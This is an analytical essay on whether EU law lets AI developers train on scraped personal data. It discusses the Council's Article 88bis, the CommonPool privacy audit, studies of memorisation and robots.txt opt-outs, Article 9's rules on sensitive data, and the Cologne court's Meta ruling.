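Some governments objected to Article 88c for reasons that had little to do with privacy. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia said the new articles threatened the GDPR's technological neutrality. The GDPR applies the same rules to a card index and a neural network, and a separate article for AI would give it a special status.

### How the Council arrived at Article 88bis

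In April 2026, members of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation, took an explicit stance against Article 88c, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 May the Council had changed course, and a new draft again suggested that AI systems may rely on legitimate interest, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that much of the reform had moved into future EDPB guidance and into recitals, the explanatory passages that influence how courts read a law but do not bind in the same way as its articles.

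The governments were due to agree on the package at the end of June. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech trade association AAVIT, a group led by Germany asked for more time. The Council then took the item off its agenda. In September a leaked draft from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, restored a full article on AI, now numbered 88bis. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October.

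Article 88bis allows controllers to rely on a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) to process personal data for developing and operating an AI system or model. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the article also requires safeguards and the Article 21 right to object for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. A separate, narrower exception covers special categories of data. The Council described its changes as "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal data" and on the need for safeguards.

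### Whether Article 88bis would make AI processing lawful automatically

noyb reads the agreed text as a general permission. In its view, processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, because the law would assume that the company has an overriding legitimate interest. Schrems called this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Cornelißen reads the same article differently and says that the balancing test remains, because it belongs to Article 6(1)(f).

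Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better. A provision that allows processing on the basis of Article 6(1)(f) brings in that article's conditions, including necessity and the balancing of interests, unless it provides otherwise. noyb is also less absolute in places. Schrems says that AI companies' profits would "typically" prevail over privacy, which implies that somebody still has to weigh the interests in each case.

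Recital 47 of the GDPR states that direct marketing may be regarded as a legitimate interest, but that general statement did not decide the outcome when the Court of Justice considered Meta's personalised advertising in 2023. The Court took note of the recital, applied the balancing test and found that users' interests overrode Meta's.

The European teachers' unions state the worry more carefully than noyb does. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), written about the leaked September draft, accepts that the balancing test in Article 6(1)(f) would remain. But ETUCE worries that Article 88bis would create a "legislative presumption" that AI processing has significant value to society, which would tilt the balance against students and teachers every time.

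This could well happen, because developers can already meet the first condition easily, and a court that assumes the legislature meant to change something may look for the change in the balancing test. An article also carries more weight than a recital. ETUCE also objected that the leaked draft had dropped protections in the Commission's version, including those on children, data minimisation and transparency. A company could argue that the legislature had considered and rejected these protections.

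noyb calls the remaining safeguards empty, because the Council refers only to Article 21 and to Article 24, a general duty to take suitable measures, and both apply already. For scraping this is largely correct. People can already object to processing based on legitimate interest, so repeating the right gives them nothing new. Where a developer relies on another basis, such as a contract with its users, the Council's text would extend the right, since Article 21 does not normally cover that situation. The people who would gain are therefore mostly customers, while those whose data a scraper collected would have to make do with the present right and lose the unconditional one that the Commission had offered.

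### The German vote and the next steps

noyb says the Council approved the article with Germany's support, but Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia, as Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because the vote was on the entire package. Germany's reported complaints concerned the lack of an impact assessment, the rules on cookie banners and the protection of trade secrets. It had asked for more deregulation in March, when it proposed in the Council of the EU's *DE's comments on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that small and medium-sized enterprises and low-risk processing could fall outside the GDPR. In September noyb also published a German paper that it described as a proposal for "massive liberalization" in favour of AI companies. Germany's vote against the package is thus poor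 evidence that it opposes Article 88bis.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission can begin only after that. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for data subjects' rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

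In late November the change was still a proposal, and some of the people who would apply it opposed it. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry. The result is also hard to interpret as a verdict on Article 88bis, because legitimate interest already requires no consent.

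## Whether the safeguards can work, and what follows for sensitive data

Under Article 88bis, a developer would still need safeguards to pass the balancing test. Filters and opt-outs count in the developer's favor on the assumption that they greatly reduce the personal data that end up in a model. Researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

### What a filter can recognise

The EDPB asks developers to filter out personal data in a recognisable format. Software does this by searching for patterns of characters. A US social security number, for example, usually appears as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and four digits, so a short rule can find and delete every string of that shape. For payment card numbers, the software can also calculate the check digit, which rules out most random numbers. These checks take little enough computation to run on billions of pages.

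The method fails with most of the data that Article 9 protects. "My neighbour hasn't worked since her second round of chemotherapy" reveals a person's health but contains no number or fixed format. A list of medical words would catch this sentence, but it would also remove encyclopaedia articles about cancer and miss a statement that a man "injects before every meal". A language model used as a filter can recognise many such sentences, but it also has to judge whether each one concerns a real, identifiable person, and it will sometimes be wrong.

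### The CommonPool audit

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. The images come from web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022. The dataset's curators had filtered out sexual and toxic material and run a face detector, and the standard download blurs the faces the detector found.

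In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset, about 12.8 million samples, although a fifth of the images were no longer available. They extracted the text in the images, then searched that text and the captions with keywords and Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that combines pattern rules with name-recognition software. They then checked flagged samples by hand.

They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and social security numbers. They also found 805 legible, apparently genuine CVs and cover letters, and matched 168 of them to real people through LinkedIn profiles or other online sources. From this they estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 such documents, some of which disclose a disability, a religion or a criminal record. They also estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

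One image shows a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and health condition. Blurring the face would leave the caption intact, and a search for number formats would find nothing in it. Presidio flagged about 8,900 captions as containing medical information, but many of its detections across all categories were false, including random strings it mistook for identity or account numbers. A developer relying on such a tool would delete harmless text and keep some revealing text.

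The curators' main privacy measures were face blurring and an opt-out tool, so the audit does not show how much personal data a thorough text filter would leave behind. It is also unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool. However, CommonPool overlaps substantially with the older LAION-5B dataset, parts of which the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen used for their image generators. Chatbot developers work with far more text and may filter it more carefully, but outsiders can rarely check because companies often do not disclose their training data. Because the controller must prove that its safeguards are effective, this lack of evidence counts against the developer.

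### What a model retains

Personal data in a training set can do more harm if the model repeats it. Hong and colleagues recount that earlier researchers extracted personal information from ChatGPT and near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen. These attacks show that extraction is possible, but not how often an ordinary user would receive someone's private details.

Whether the safeguards work depends largely on how often information is repeated in the training data. The data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg thinks that information which occurs only once will probably be lost among the rest. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne (2025) adopted this view when it allowed Meta to train AI on its users' public posts. This is a good reason to remove duplicates, as the EDPB recommends, but a great deal of material is copied across the web. Of the 168 matched documents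 in CommonPool, 20 appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Hong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that removing some personal information can lead a model to memorise what the filter missed.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) compared memorisation in two small language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One was trained on a large web corpus, and the other on the same corpus without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt as of January 2025. The researchers gave each model the openings of 12,800 *New York Times* articles and compared its continuations with the originals. Leaving out the blocked sites reduced the score for the longest verbatim match only from 23.1 to 21.3.

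Republishing probably explains part of this. The share of documents containing a long passage identical to one on the newspaper's site fell by only about a quarter, because other sites had copied the articles. Similarly, a developer that excludes a patient forum could still collect a patient's story from a site that reposted it.

Larger models scored higher on the same test. In one model family, the score rose from 19.5 at 0.5 billion parameters to 31.0 at 7 billion. Leading commercial models are probably much larger, though their developers may do more to prevent repetition. The test used news articles, so its scores don't measure how often any model would reveal a diagnosis.

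### What opt-outs cost

The comparison also bears on necessity, because a developer might argue that it cannot build a good model without the sites that object to scraping. Leaving those sites out removed 8 per cent of the training text. Training on the smaller corpus gave an average score of 42.8 across ten general benchmarks, compared with 42.5 for the full corpus, which is no meaningful difference. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6.

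Medicine was the clearest exception. When the researchers added blocked medical sites late in training, the score on a test of biomedical research questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0. On this evidence, the developer of a medical assistant has a somewhat better case for ignoring robots.txt than the developer of a general chatbot, whose case is weak.

Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would grow with larger models or as more sites opt out. They also measured the effect of excluding sites that opt out, which is different from the effect of excluding personal data. In the corpus that respected opt-outs, the share of news articles fell and that of personal blogs rose. This supports Zyte's complaint that robots.txt is a poor guide to where personal data are.

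Three of the researchers also led Apertus, a Swiss language model project. The developers, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), describe its models as "open and compliant" in *Apertus*, but an authority would still have to test that description against the GDPR.

### Objecting before and after training

The EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Meta told the Cologne court that where it could not delete data, it would at least not use them in future training, so the information would in effect fade. Excluding the data helps with the next model but does little about the personal data already in the current one.

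A right to object is therefore most useful before training starts, and it was important to the outcome of the Cologne case. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, wanted to stop Meta from training on adult users' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction. It found that users could reasonably expect this training only for material posted from 26 June 2024, the starting date Meta had first announced. It still allowed Meta to use older posts, mainly because users had about six weeks to object and could also make their posts private.

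The court thus asked what people could expect when they posted, which is a stricter test than a literal reading of recital 47. By that test, someone who posted on a forum in 2012 could not have expected AI training either, and a scraper would usually not notify them or give them six weeks to object. The court remarked that web scraping would intrude considerably more on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not work there.

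### Why Article 9 is harder to satisfy

With strong safeguards, a controller can pass the balancing test, but Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data has no exception for legitimate interest. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne explains that the Court of Justice also reads this prohibition broadly. Data count as health data if someone can deduce a person's health from them, whether or not the controller wanted to know. If a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive data during collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

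Almost any large crawl will contain sensitive data, and the exceptions for consent and for data manifestly made public rarely help a scraper. If someone writes online about a neighbour's cancer, the neighbour has neither consented nor published anything.

A strict reading of Article 9 would make most large-scale scraping unlawful, however good the safeguards. The EDPB accepts that some special-category data will probably get past the safeguards, and that scraping such data is unlawful if EU data protection law cannot justify it. It looks to a judgment about search engines for a way to avoid that outcome.

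### The search engine judgment

In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), four people sued the French data protection authority over removing links from search results. Search engines had the same difficulty as AI developers, because they process pages about people's illnesses and political views without asking them. The Court of Justice ruled on 24 September 2019 that the prohibition on processing such data covers search engines too, as announced in the CJEU's *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data applies also* (2019).

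However, the prohibition binds a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and only when it checks a link after a request from the person concerned, so Google did not have to check the whole web in advance. The operator must in principle grant such a request, subject to the exceptions in the law, according to the ruling reproduced in *CJEU Case C-136/17/ Judgment* by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) pointed out that nobody had ever established which exception Google was relying on.

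The EDPB thinks the judgment can be relevant to AI training, but only for incidental and residual processing, meaning processing that the controller did not intend and that occurs despite measures to prevent it. A developer has to show that its case meets four conditions:

- The processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
- It includes special categories of data only incidentally and residually, never intentionally.
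- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether and to what extent such data are included, and therefore to prevent their collection.
- The developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the dissemination of such data.

The measures apply at every stage, from before data collection to the model's use. Before collection, the developer must set precise criteria, apply filters and exclude sites that structurally contain sensitive data. After collection, it must delete any special-category data immediately or as soon as it identifies them, and when a person makes a plausible request. During development, it must test the model, filter its output and protect it against attempts to extract such data. Once the model is in use, the developer must monitor the output constantly and, if sensitive data appear, improve the filters or restrict certain prompts.

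This is much more than the Court required of Google, which could wait for a request. The EDPB does not say which similarities to a search engine are relevant, so developers cannot tell whether they meet even the first condition. The third condition is also hard to reconcile with the duty to filter, because a developer with a very good filter cannot easily claim that sensitive data are impossible to find. The condition makes more sense if it applies to the data left after filtering.

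The word "residual" is also a problem because the EDPB sets no limit on how much data may remain after filtering. A filter that removes identity numbers but misses most descriptions of illness could leave most of the health data from the original crawl in place. A developer that has never measured what remains will struggle to show that it is residual.

### What corresponds to delisting

When a search engine delists a page, it removes the page's link from the results for a person's name, but the page stays online. A language model has no such link to remove. The closest equivalent is an output filter, which leaves the information in the model but is meant to stop users from seeing it.

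An output filter is less reliable than delisting because it has to recognise the same fact in any wording and in many languages. If the developer releases the model for download, others can run it without the filter. The person affected also has more trouble knowing what to ask for, because a model's answers vary from one prompt to the next, whereas anyone can find an unwelcome link by searching for their own name.

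Retraining without the data would be more thorough but expensive. Unlearning, a set of techniques for removing specific data from a trained model, would come closest to a real remedy. The EDPB says unlearning could replace output filters or retraining if the techniques advance enough to guarantee deletion.

The comparison with search engines favours developers in one respect. A search engine is built to find pages about a named person, while a language model may never repeat a fact it saw once, so the average risk to each person is probably lower. But a rule that applies only after someone makes a request works well only if granting the request can undo the processing. This is not fully possible with a trained model, so the EDPB had good reason to demand measures before training as well.

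### The Cologne court's approach

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne relied much more heavily on requests. It accepted that Meta's dataset would certainly include special categories of data. It applied the exception for data manifestly made public to such data that users had posted about themselves, but not to what they had posted about other people, such as a friend's illness. For data about other people, the court held that the prohibition needed "activation" by a request from the person concerned, at least where the company was not targeting sensitive data.

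The court based this on *GC and Others* and on the EU's AI Act. It reasoned that the legislature wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that developers trained models on huge amounts of scraped data. Since the AI Act contains no exception for sensitive data processed unintentionally in such training, the court inferred that the legislature had assumed the training was not unlawful in principle.

Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law firm's commentary, calls the court's reasoning on Article 9 compelling. But the argument from the AI Act is weak, because the court had noted that the Act in principle leaves the GDPR unaffected. The Court of Justice had also refused to make Article 9's prohibition depend on what a company is trying to find out. The Cologne judges did not follow those rulings because they considered the cases, which concerned personalised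 advertising and online orders of pharmacy medicines, too different.

In lecture slides, the German lawyer Flemming Moos (2025) described the Article 9 argument as on "thin ice", although he agreed with the aim of limiting the prohibition. He also listed the higher regional court in Schleswig as taking a different view. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the Cologne judges had doubts too. They could not consult the Court of Justice in urgent proceedings and left a possible referral to the main case.

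A scraper would find it hard to rely on this ruling. Meta could notify its users and let them object, but the court conceded that people mentioned in someone else's posts could not use these controls themselves. Someone whose illness a stranger described on a website is even less likely to learn that they can make a request.

### The Council's proposed exception

EU legislators could add the missing exception. According to a presidency paper of the Council of the EU, the Commission proposed one, subject to safeguards, for cases where a controller does not aim to process special categories of data but some remain. As Cornelißen summarises it, the version the Council agreed in October 2026 allows such data to be present only incidentally and residually. It requires a company that finds such data to delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, to keep them out of the model's output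 and away from third parties.

This would give developers a more secure legal position than the EDPB's draft guidelines, because they would no longer have to show that they resemble a search engine. It would also protect people better than the Cologne court's approach in one respect, since the duty to delete would begin when the company finds the data, even if no one has requested deletion. For trained models, output filters would often become the accepted substitute for deletion.

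The word "finds" weakens the protection, because a developer that does not look for sensitive data will find very little. The protection would therefore depend on how thorough a search the law requires. The EDPB's draft is stronger on this point because it requires filtering before collection and regular checks on whether the measures work. The exception would lift only the prohibition in Article 9, so an authority could still count a careless search against the developer in the balancing test.
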